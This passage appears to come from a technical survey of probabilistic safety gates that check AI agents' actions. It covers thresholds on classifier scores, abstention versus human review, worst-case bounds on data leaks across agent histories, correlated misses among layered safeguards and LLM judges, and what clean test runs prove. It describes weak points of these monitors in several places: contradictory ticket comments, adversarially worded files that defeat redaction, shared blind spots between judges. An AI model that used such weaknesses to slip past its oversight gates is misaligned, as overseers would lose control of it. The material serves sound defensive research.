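Besanson ran the design with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The two models made 36,000 readings of artificial tickets, which cost $8.26 in total. In some runs, Besanson altered 10% or 30% of the relevant statements by deleting them or adding a comment that contradicted them.

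Misreadings changed 13 of 21,000 verdicts from deny to allow. All 13 came from three altered tickets with contradictory statements, which Besanson ran through several combinations of model, policy and share of altered statements.

In one of the three cases, a manager had approved the change but the approval had expired, so the gate should have denied it. The added comment claimed that the approval log was empty. Jev's score for "no approval recorded" was the only one to clear its threshold, so the gate did not treat the case as uncertain and stored that value as a fact. The policy happened to allow the resulting combination of facts. A careful human reader would have noticed that the ticket contradicted itself and asked someone.

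Thirteen in 21,000 is a low rate, but the tickets came from templates, so it doesn't predict how common such errors are in live systems, and Besanson doesn't claim that it does. The live rate would depend on how many real tickets contradict themselves and on who can add comments, because an attacker could write the contradiction that helps them most.

The union bound held wherever Besanson had calculated it in advance, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the limits were loose. In the first set of tickets, the calculated limits on wrongful permissions ranged from 4.0% to 10.6%, while no group of 700 verdicts contained more than one wrongful permission (0.14%). Even the lowest limit would have been broken only by at least 28. The limits are this loose partly because 150 tickets without an error cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 2% per fact.

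Both models' scores separated true statements from false ones well, but they were not calibrated. Besanson tested each model on two sets of tickets, and a standard statistical test rejected calibration all four times. Jev's fitted threshold for accepting a statement was 0.28 for "no approval recorded" and 0.95 for one of the approval dates. Using 0.8 throughout would have been much too strict for the first and too lax for the second.

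For Claude Haiku 4.5, no threshold kept errors on "no approval recorded" within 1%, so the gate could never accept that value. This left the approval unknown in 24% of tickets, even when nobody had altered them.

Besanson also compared pairs of policies that give identical verdicts when every fact is right but need the model to read different facts. With 30% of statements altered, the policy that relied on fewer readings had fewer wrong verdicts in all four comparisons. In one comparison, using Jev, 9.4% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 19.4% for the other policy. Both policies had the same number of wrongful permissions because both depended on the approval text. A designer should compare the sums of error rates in the union bound rather than the number of facts, since one fact with a 20% error rate is far worse than two with 0.1% each.

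### Denying unknowns or asking a person

A gate can pass unknown cases to a person instead of denying them. Besanson compared the two policies on the same readings. Coverage, the share of cases that the gate decides by itself, is always 100% when the gate denies unknown cases.

| Model and share of statements altered | Wrong verdicts when the gate denies unknowns | Coverage when a person gets the unknowns | Wrong verdicts among the cases the gate still decides |
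|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Jev, 10% | 4.3% | 84.6% | 0.3% |
| Jev, 30% | 10.7% | 60.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 6.4% | 75.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% | 9.4% | 62.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 30% | 14.7% | 40.9% | 1.8% |

Asking a person greatly reduced wrongful denials but did not reduce wrongful permissions. The only wrongful permission in these runs (Jev, 30% altered) happened under both arrangements, because the gate did not classify that ticket as uncertain and so did not refer it to a person.

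Human review can add considerable work. With unaltered tickets and Claude Haiku 4.5, 171 of 700 requests would go to a person. Besanson's counts imply that only 45 of these deserved approval and the other 126 should be denied. Code could avoid some of these reviews by first trying every possible value of the unknown fact and denying the request if none would lead to permission.

The benefit also depends on people reading what they approve. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) warn in *VeriWeave Govern* that a gate which sends people too many low-risk cases may lead them to approve mechanically or bypass the gate. If that happens, cases marked "unknown" are allowed in practice.

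### Testing a claim of compliance "by design"

Abstention cannot provide some of the guarantees claimed for it. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) is a router for banks and other regulated companies, which often have to keep personal data within one country or region. Before any language model reads a query, a small classifier gives it one of six labels, which combine three levels of difficulty with whether the query contains personal data. Queries labeled as containing personal data go to a local model, and the rest can go to cheaper models elsewhere. If the classifier's confidence in its best label is below 80%, code treats the query as difficult and personal, the strictest label, and keeps it local. Dey describes this as "eliminating data residency violations by design".

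The design guarantees that a query stays local if the classifier labels it personal or has less than 80% confidence in its label, whatever the query contains. The law requires personal data to stay local, and the design ensures this only if the classifier never labels a personal query harmless with at least 80% confidence. Dey concedes that a misclassified query could violate the requirement, and suggests a higher threshold for companies with zero tolerance. A higher threshold would keep more of the doubtful queries local, but not the personal queries that the classifier labels harmless with near-certainty.

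The 80% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. It lets a query go abroad when the classifier gives 80% to a harmless label and the remaining 20% to labels for personal data. By the formula p < r/L, sending it is a good choice only if a leak is at most five times as bad as needlessly keeping a query local, a ratio few banks would accept.

Dey reports 99.2% accuracy and "near-perfect" detection of personal data. At a million queries a month, the volume in Dey's cost example, that accuracy means about 8,000 wrong labels. Many of those would be harmless mistakes about difficulty, and the 80% rule would catch others, so the number of leaks should be much smaller, but there would still be some.

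The classifier also reads only the first 128 tokens of a query, or roughly 100 English words, while the router forwards the whole text. If a customer pastes in a long complaint with an account number in the last line, the classifier may correctly label the opening as containing nothing personal, with enough confidence that the 80% rule has no effect. Dey considers 128 tokens sufficient because queries are rarely longer. The benchmark queries averaged between 6 and 33 tokens, so they hardly tested what happens when a query exceeds the limit. Code could simply count the tokens and keep every longer query local, without relying on the classifier.

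### Missing documents and missing labels

A gate sometimes has no score to compare with a threshold, because the document or the label does not exist. (Outages and timeouts raise a similar problem, with causes of their own.)

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues deal with missing documents. Rules in their gate, VeriWeave, can require particular kinds of evidence, such as an approved change ticket and a plan for undoing the change. The gate denies a requested action if any deny rule matches. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if a rule demands one, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other requests.

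Mohsenzadegan and colleagues prove that removing evidence cannot create a new permission when no deny rule matches the request. Each requirement needs an acceptable document of the right kind, so removing a document cannot help meet one. An agent therefore gains nothing by leaving out the change ticket. When they switched the evidence check off, the gate wrongly allowed 28.7% of their artificial cases, compared with none when all its checks were on. The generator that produced these cases was built around the same kinds of rules, so the figure shows that the check matters but doesn't measure how often it would matter in a real company.

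The condition about deny rules matters because a missing document can stop a rule from matching. For example, if a rule denies any request whose security report lists a serious fault, leaving out the report might let the request through. Similarly, VeriWeave rejects evidence that conflicts with other evidence, so an agent that withholds the conflicting document might get a bad one accepted. It is safer for the gate to fetch the records itself than to rely on what the agent submits.

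Accepting a document is also a judgement, which VeriWeave makes by comparing a fitted trust score with a threshold of 0.76. The score separated good evidence from bad very well in tests, but its average calibration gap was 22.5 percentage points. A forgery that scored high enough would count as evidence.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing labels. The conservative default of treating every unlabelled source as secret and untrustworthy from the start can stop an agent from doing harmless work. In APPA, a label records who may read a piece of data and how far to trust it. When an agent combines sources, only readers whom every source permits may read the result, which takes the sources' lowest trust level. If a source has no label, APPA adds an "unknown label" marker to the result and lets the agent continue.

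A missing label matters only when the agent attempts something that depends on it. If the office assistant has used an unlabelled floor plan in an internal summary, nothing happens. If it tries to email that summary to the haulage firm, the gate calls an approved program to work out the label. If there is no such program, or the program fails, the gate denies the request.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is as safe as labelling everything in advance, assuming the program always returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. If the program is a classifier, the guarantee again depends on the classifier's accuracy, and a confident mistake that makes a label too permissive breaks it. APPA limits the damage with a ceiling, the most permissive label that a given program may assign. For example, a company could rule that no program may open the legal department's files to outsiders,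 and that limit would hold whatever the classifier outputs.

In 1,320 test runs with APPA switched on, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The runs repeat only 44 task designs and tested the whole system together, so they give little indication of how well it resolves unknown labels.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

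Denying is a safe default only if a refusal does little harm. When an emergency doctor needs an unconscious patient's allergy record and a classifier is unsure whether the doctor is on the patient's treatment team, a refusal could kill the patient.

Under Chow's rule, the classifier abstains when its estimated probability falls between c and 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. This middle band shrinks as c rises and vanishes once c exceeds one half. The system then has to risk the less harmful error, which for an allergy record in an emergency usually means granting access.

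Hospitals handle this with "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician override a refusal and records the override for later review. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, call it a recognised clinical requirement. It replaces the guarantee that all access is authorised with one that all access is recorded. Code can enforce the new guarantee regardless of any classifier's output by writing the log entry before opening the file. Somebody still has to read the log to catch misuse of the override. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati note that if the log fails, such misuse goes undetected.

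An override also has to take effect before the refusal becomes final. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati study gates that check a list of absolute prohibitions first, and such lists are easy to get wrong. One of the researchers and three language models turned explicit restrictions from five published access policies into deny rules. Between 50% and 70% of these rules blocked something that the full policy permits, mostly because a restriction that applied to one section of the policy became a ban on everything. In a hospital, a mistaken entry on that list would presumably stop even the emergency doctor, since the gate would refuse the request before checking for an override.

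The override can be narrow, because the doctor needs to read only one patient's record for a few hours. No emergency requires a copy of the whole database.

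## How do errors add up across several checks and steps?

Several small risks can combine into a large one even when each passes its own check. The total depends on whether the errors tend to happen together, which designers rarely know. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest total risk that any pattern of overlap could produce, and have the gate compare it with a limit.

In one example, a user sends an agent two messages. One contains unreleased revenue figures for a project with a code name, and the other asks the agent to turn them into a press release. A classifier gives the figures a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the request 0.25. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so code labels both messages harmless and lets the agent send text based on them to an outside service. But the policy forbids this if either message is sensitive, and the probability that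 at least one is sensitive may be higher than 0.45.

| How the two messages are related | Chance that at least one is sensitive |
|---|---|
| The request is sensitive only when the figures are | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.45 + 0.25 − (0.45 × 0.25) = 0.59 |
| Never both sensitive | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If the company wants to block any action with a combined risk above 0.5, it should block this one unless it knows that the two risks largely overlap. It cannot apply that rule with separate thresholds, because each threshold reduces its score to a pass or fail before the scores can be added.

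All of these figures are calculated as if the classifier's scores were true probabilities, which they often are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues partly allow for this by letting engineers enter a range for each probability instead of a single number.

### Limits that do not assume independence

The lowest and highest values in the table are Fréchet bounds, the limits on a combined probability when only the separate probabilities are known. For two events A and B with probabilities a and b, they are:

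max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

"A or B" includes every case of A and every case of B, so it is at least as likely as the more likely of the two. Its probability can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound. "A and B" happens only when both do, so it can't be more likely than the rarer of the two. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. Each limit is reached under some pattern of overlap, so narrowing the range requires further information.

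Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply these limits to an agent that prepares a file for an outside vendor. The agent removes sensitive text from a.txt with a redaction tool, joins the result to b.txt, copies the combined file and sends it. The file a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9, b.txt is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails.

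| Step | If everything is independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| a.txt is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| That happens, or b.txt is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

The worst case occurs when the redaction tool fails only if a.txt is sensitive, and b.txt is sensitive only if the redaction works. A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the worst-case figure, but allow it if it assumed the errors were independent.

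The difference here is only 2.8 percentage points, but the relative error can be far larger when several things must go wrong together. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example with invented numbers. A patient with chest pain has a 3% chance of an abnormal heart trace and a 2% chance of a raised blood marker. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.06%. But 90% of such patients with the raised marker also have an abnormal trace, so the chance of both is 1.8%, which is 30 times as high. Assuming independence gives a 0.07% risk of heart disease, when the actual risk is between 1.5% and 2.1%.

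### Running the same redactor twice

Multiplying failure rates makes repeated checks look more reliable than they are when the checks miss the same things. For example, a redaction tool that does not recognise a project's code name on the first run will not recognise it on the second. If the tool fails 10% of the time, running it twice therefore leaves the risk at 10%, whereas two independent checks would both fail only 1% of the time.

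In the vendor example, a second run on a.txt would appear to cut the total risk from 27.2% to 20.7%, but the worst case would stay at 30%. The detector that Agyemang and colleagues tested had no pattern for employee numbers, and running it again would not have added one. A different tool might help if it does not miss the same text.

### Turning a history of actions into a graph

An agent may run dozens of commands before it sends anything, so a gate needs a systematic way to do these calculations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a programming language based on if-then rules. Each command in the agent's history adds a rule about which files are now sensitive.

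| What the command does | When the resulting file is sensitive |
|---|---|
| Copies a file | When the original is |
| Merges two files | When either of them is |
| Redacts a file | When the original is and the redaction fails |
| Creates a clean file | Never |
| Creates a file known to be sensitive | Always |

The rules link the facts into a graph that runs from the starting facts to the fact the gate has to check. The vendor example has three starting facts with known probabilities: that a.txt is sensitive, that b.txt is sensitive and that the redaction fails. The other three facts are whether the redacted file, the merged file and the outgoing copy are sensitive.

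A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the exact worst case. A solver assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts. Combinations that contradict the rules get zero, and the probabilities of the rest must agree with the known starting probabilities. The solver finds the assignment that makes a sensitive outgoing file most likely while meeting these conditions.

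This quickly becomes impractical because n facts have 2ⁿ combinations. Six facts have 64 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, and the gate has to decide while the agent waits.

### A faster limit that is never too low

Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this by tracking only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For n facts, this takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 numbers, one of which is fixed at 1. That is 28 numbers for six facts and 496 for 30. They arrange the numbers in a square table, or matrix, called M.

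Each rule translates exactly into a probability formula. For a merge, the probability that the new file is sensitive is P(u) + P(w) − P(u and w), where u and w are the events that the first and second source files are sensitive. For a redaction, it is the probability that the original file is sensitive and the tool fails. Both formulas involve only two facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that, for any Datalog policy and any finite history, rules that depend on more than two facts can be split into smaller ones by adding intermediate facts.

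Not every matrix of this kind could come from real probabilities. The solver rules out many impossible ones by requiring M to be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative average square. Real probabilities always meet this condition, because squares are never negative, but some impossible matrices meet it too. The solver therefore searches all the real possibilities plus some impossible ones, and the maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller:

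exact worst case ≤ semidefinite limit

If the gate allows an action only when the semidefinite limit is at most 20%, the exact worst case for any allowed action is also at most 20%. The only error the approximation can cause is a needless refusal. The guarantee still depends on the starting probabilities. If the redaction tool fails 30% of the time but the engineer entered 10%, the limit can be too low.

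### Tests on 574 agent histories

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 histories of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 histories of tool-using agents from the ATBench benchmark. The Intercode histories never sent anything out, so they added a final step that shared the output.

The researchers compared the semidefinite method with three others. Praline, a program by Wang and colleagues, also calculates safe upper limits but can take much longer, so the researchers stopped it after 15 seconds and used whatever looser limit it had reached. The independence method simulated each history 10,000 times, treating errors as unrelated. The separate-thresholds method turned every probability into a yes or no at the start, using whichever of nine thresholds worked best overall.

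In the table, "caught" (the paper's "security") is the share of histories above the risk limit that the method blocked. "Justified" (the paper's "utility") is the share of blocked histories that were above the limit.

| Risk limit | Method | Intercode: caught | Intercode: justified | ATBench: caught | ATBench: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Semidefinite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
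| 20% | Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | Independence | 60.0% | 100% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 20% | Separate thresholds | 71.6% | 98.6% | 83.5% | 100% |
| 50% | Semidefinite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | Independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| 50% | Separate thresholds | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 80% | Semidefinite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
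| 80% | Praline | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 80% | Independence | 63.6% | 100% | 78.7% | 100% |
| 80% | Separate thresholds | 93.9% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 94.9% |

The semidefinite method averaged 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, while Praline averaged 1.0 and 7.2. The semidefinite method was slower on a third benchmark, about leaks from cryptographic software, where it took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3.

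The perfect scores for catching risky histories add little to the theorem, which already guaranteed them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues counted a history as risky if its exact worst case was above the limit, whether or not any data leaked. A method that never underestimates the worst case must score 100% on that measure. The useful findings are that the method was fast and rarely blocked anything below the limit.

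The starting probabilities were also random numbers, not measurements of real classifiers or redaction tools. The tests excluded every history with more than 12 starting facts and rules in total, because scoring required the exact answer. They therefore provide little evidence about long histories, where an approximation is most needed.

The comparison probably also exaggerates the harm from assuming independence. In the main test, the independence method drew each probability at random between its lower and upper limits, which made its estimates lower than if it had used the upper limits. When it used the upper limits in a later test on Intercode, the share of risky histories it caught rose to 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% at the three risk limits. At the 20% and 80% limits, most of the shortfall in the table seems to come from the lower inputs.

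### Long histories, known correlations and attackers

A worst-case limit can become too cautious to use. Suppose the office assistant writes a report from 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being confidential. The worst-case chance that at least one is confidential is 100%, because it's possible that no two files are ever confidential together. The chance would be 64% if the files were independent, and only 5% if they were always confidential together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can rise to 100% over a long history even when every starting probability is tiny. They see this as the unavoidable result of assuming nothing about overlap.

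Knowing something about the overlap lowers the worst case. If the two messages in the first example are positively correlated, meaning that both are sensitive more often than they would be if independent, the worst case falls from 0.70 to 0.59. Files in the same folder may well be related in this way. In one Intercode test, the researchers specified that all the files in a history were positively correlated and that all redaction failures were independent. At the 20% limit, 39.4% of the independence method's blocks were unnecessary, compared with 1.8% for the semidefinite method, which can use this information.

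However, a mistaken claim about correlation can make the limit too low. The claim in that test that redaction failures are independent is risky to copy, because it fails when the same tool is run repeatedly.

The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot change the error rates, which is doubtful for the office assistant. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say the assumption is reasonable if the tool's inputs come only from trusted sources, or if the tool can withstand any change an attacker could make. If an attacker could word a.txt so that redaction always failed, the worst case in the vendor example would rise from 30% to 100%. An engineer can allow for this by assigning a failure probability of 1 to any tool that attackers can influence. The limit then holds, but it is no lower than it would be without the tool.

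### Safeguards that miss the same things

Many systems place several safeguards in a row, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. Harm gets through only if every safeguard fails. Positive correlation between their failures therefore raises the risk, although it lowers the risk from merging files.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they coincide perfectly. By the Fréchet bounds, a designer who knows only the individual failure rates cannot guarantee a joint failure rate lower than that of the best single safeguard.

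For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. When ρ = 0, the probability that both miss is the product of their individual miss probabilities. A positive ρ makes the second safeguard less useful, but that safeguard still helps if it stops anything the first one lets through.

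*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how errors add up in gates that check an agent's actions. It tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that a gate should block.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

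Adding the second judge halved the misses, but would have cut them by about nine-tenths if the judges had erred independently. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges.

Yang also expresses each result as an equivalent number of independent layers, n = ln(P) / ln(g), where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Counting a referral to a person as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different suppliers hardly helped. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, paired with each of the others, was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two judges from one supplier.

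Improving one layer can also fail to make the whole system safer. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% by the same count. But the judges already caught every extra action the new rules caught, so no combination of three judges and the rules let through fewer actions than before.

These results favour pairing a model with fixed rules, with some reservations. No attacker adapted to the gates during the test. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test could not establish that they were independent. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set covering cloud systems and other areas they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

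Adding judges soon stops helping when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The number of effective votes, meaning the equivalent number of independent judges, is k / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. With nine judges and r = 0.391, that is 2.2, and adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

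Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That makes the result more relevant to a label like "confidential", because people also disagree about what is confidential.

### Why models fail together

A shared supplier or base model explains part of the overlap in errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with about 7, so most of the excess remained between models that shared neither. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike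 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Using better models may therefore strengthen each safeguard but make a second one less useful as a backup.

The overlap could be especially harmful where one family of models does every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if the same family writes, reviews and tests a piece of software, it tends to overlook the same flaws at each stage.

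Some cases may be hard for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around two older open models. Request difficulty explained much of the shared failure on the main model, and about half as large a share on the other. They could not show that the particular combination of safeguards caused the rest. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. A new base model will not help much with files that are hard for every model.

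Backups can reduce failures even when their errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents instead. The agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. But taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that a clearer definition of "confidential" might help several classifiers at once.

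In the office assistant, a second language model would probably give the warehouse memo a low score, as the first did, because the memo reads like routine logistics. A rule that blocks every file from the personnel department's folder would catch the memo if it was stored there, regardless of how it reads. To find out how well two safeguards work together, the company should run both on the same known confidential files and count the ones that both miss. Calculating a statistical bound from that count is safer than multiplying two separate bounds.

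## What does a test with no failures prove?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for cases like those in the test. It cannot show that the rate is zero, and the limit falls slowly as the test grows. After 150 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 2%.

### The limit for a clean run

Suppose the office assistant's classifier misses a fraction p of confidential files. It then labels one confidential file correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent files all correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

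(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

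| Trials without a failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 150 | 1.98% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Just under 0.01% (one in 10,000) |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the trial counts for 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Kaur (2026) gives the count for 0.01% in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The second row is the sampling floor that made Besanson's limits on wrongful permissions so loose.

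The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular classifier is safe. If the true failure rate is above the limit, a clean run happens less than 5% of the time. Bad systems pass smaller tests much more often. Kaur calculates that a model which fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If the model fails once in 10,000 prompts, the chance of a clean run is 95%.

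Clean tests are still good evidence about common failures. By Kaur's formula, a clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps distinguish those two rates.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on volume. If the assistant labels 50,000 confidential files a year, a limit of one in 10,000 still allows an average of five misses a year.

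### What counts as one trial

The formula requires independent trials. Ten contracts based on one template are not independent, because a classifier that recognises one will probably recognise the others. A standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the company tests 300 files based on 30 templates and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The test is then equivalent to one with about 158 independent files, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for any limit a company publishes.

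Published results sometimes leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, stated that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The failure rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

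Evaluators also have to convert a limit for single attempts into a limit for many attempts, and the result depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous multi-stage task. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each stage. In one example, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four stages. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage.

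If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four stages in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could begin at 166 points in a series of 169 single-stage attempts, so the probability of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.006%, or about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support a 1% limit for only 10 attempts. A gate can therefore allow more attempts at the same limit by making a refused multi-step request start again from the beginning. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in service than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

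### Conformal prediction

The calculations so far estimate the failure rate of a finished classifier. Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable failure rate and uses cases with known answers to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the usual version, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. It works with any model, however inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

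Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati adapted the method to a gate that grants or denies requests. Their version would work as follows in the office assistant.

1. The company collects n files that it knows to be confidential, and the classifier scores how public each one looks.
2. When a new file arrives, code counts k, the number of known confidential files that look at least as public as the new one.
3. The gate releases the new file only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the acceptable failure rate.

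With 99 known confidential files and α = 5%, the gate releases a new file only if at most four of the 99 look at least as public as it does. If the new file is also confidential and resembles the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most public-looking and being released. A bad classifier does not raise that chance, but it makes the gate hold back more public files.

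The 5% is an average over all confidential files. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. Those predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. Similarly, the assistant's gate could catch nearly every supplier contract, miss most memos about unannounced plans, and still meet its target. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where the average can hide poor results on hard prompts.

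No method can remove this problem without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, a prediction range with a 95% guarantee for each patient must be infinitely wide on average. They also consider a weaker guarantee of 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can meet it by being right 99.5% of the time overall, since even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution. A more useful guarantee is possible for a limited family of groups chosen in advance, so the company could calibrate separately for contracts and memos if it has enough of each.

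A gate can also meet its target on average but fail on the requests that matter most. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested their gate on an artificial access policy, with a target of granting at most 5% of the requests it should have refused. It granted 4.7% of them, but it also granted 4.6% of the requests on a list of absolute prohibitions. When code checked requests against that list after the gate, it blocked all the prohibited ones.

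The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the known cases and the new one is equally likely. The guarantee fails if conditions change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), answer sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so under the original conditions. When the model was shown a unanimous wrong opinion, the sets contained the right answer 73.9% of the time, and 47.4% of the time in one targeted band of cases.

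### Keeping errors within a budget

Risk control is a related method for systems that can abstain. The engineer sets a limit, such as a 5% error rate among the cases the system accepts, and a confidence level, such as 90%. Code then searches the calibration cases for the most permissive threshold that stays within the limit after adding a margin for sampling error. The method guarantees that at least 90% of possible calibration samples would lead to a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit. This guarantee also applies to an average over cases and requires exchangeability.

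*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares four ways of setting the margin. The study ran 100 trials in each of nine artificial settings, which combined three budgets with three underlying error rates. Each trial used 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases. The table gives results for an underlying error rate of 10%.

| Margin for luck | 5% budget: cases accepted | 5% budget: trials over budget | 10% budget: cases accepted | 10% budget: trials over budget |
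|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("naive") | 84.7% | 49% | 98.2% | 9% |
| Hoeffding, a simple but loose formula | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, exact for right-or-wrong outcomes | 0.8% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| A newer limit based on betting | 0.8% | 0% | 49.4% | 0% |

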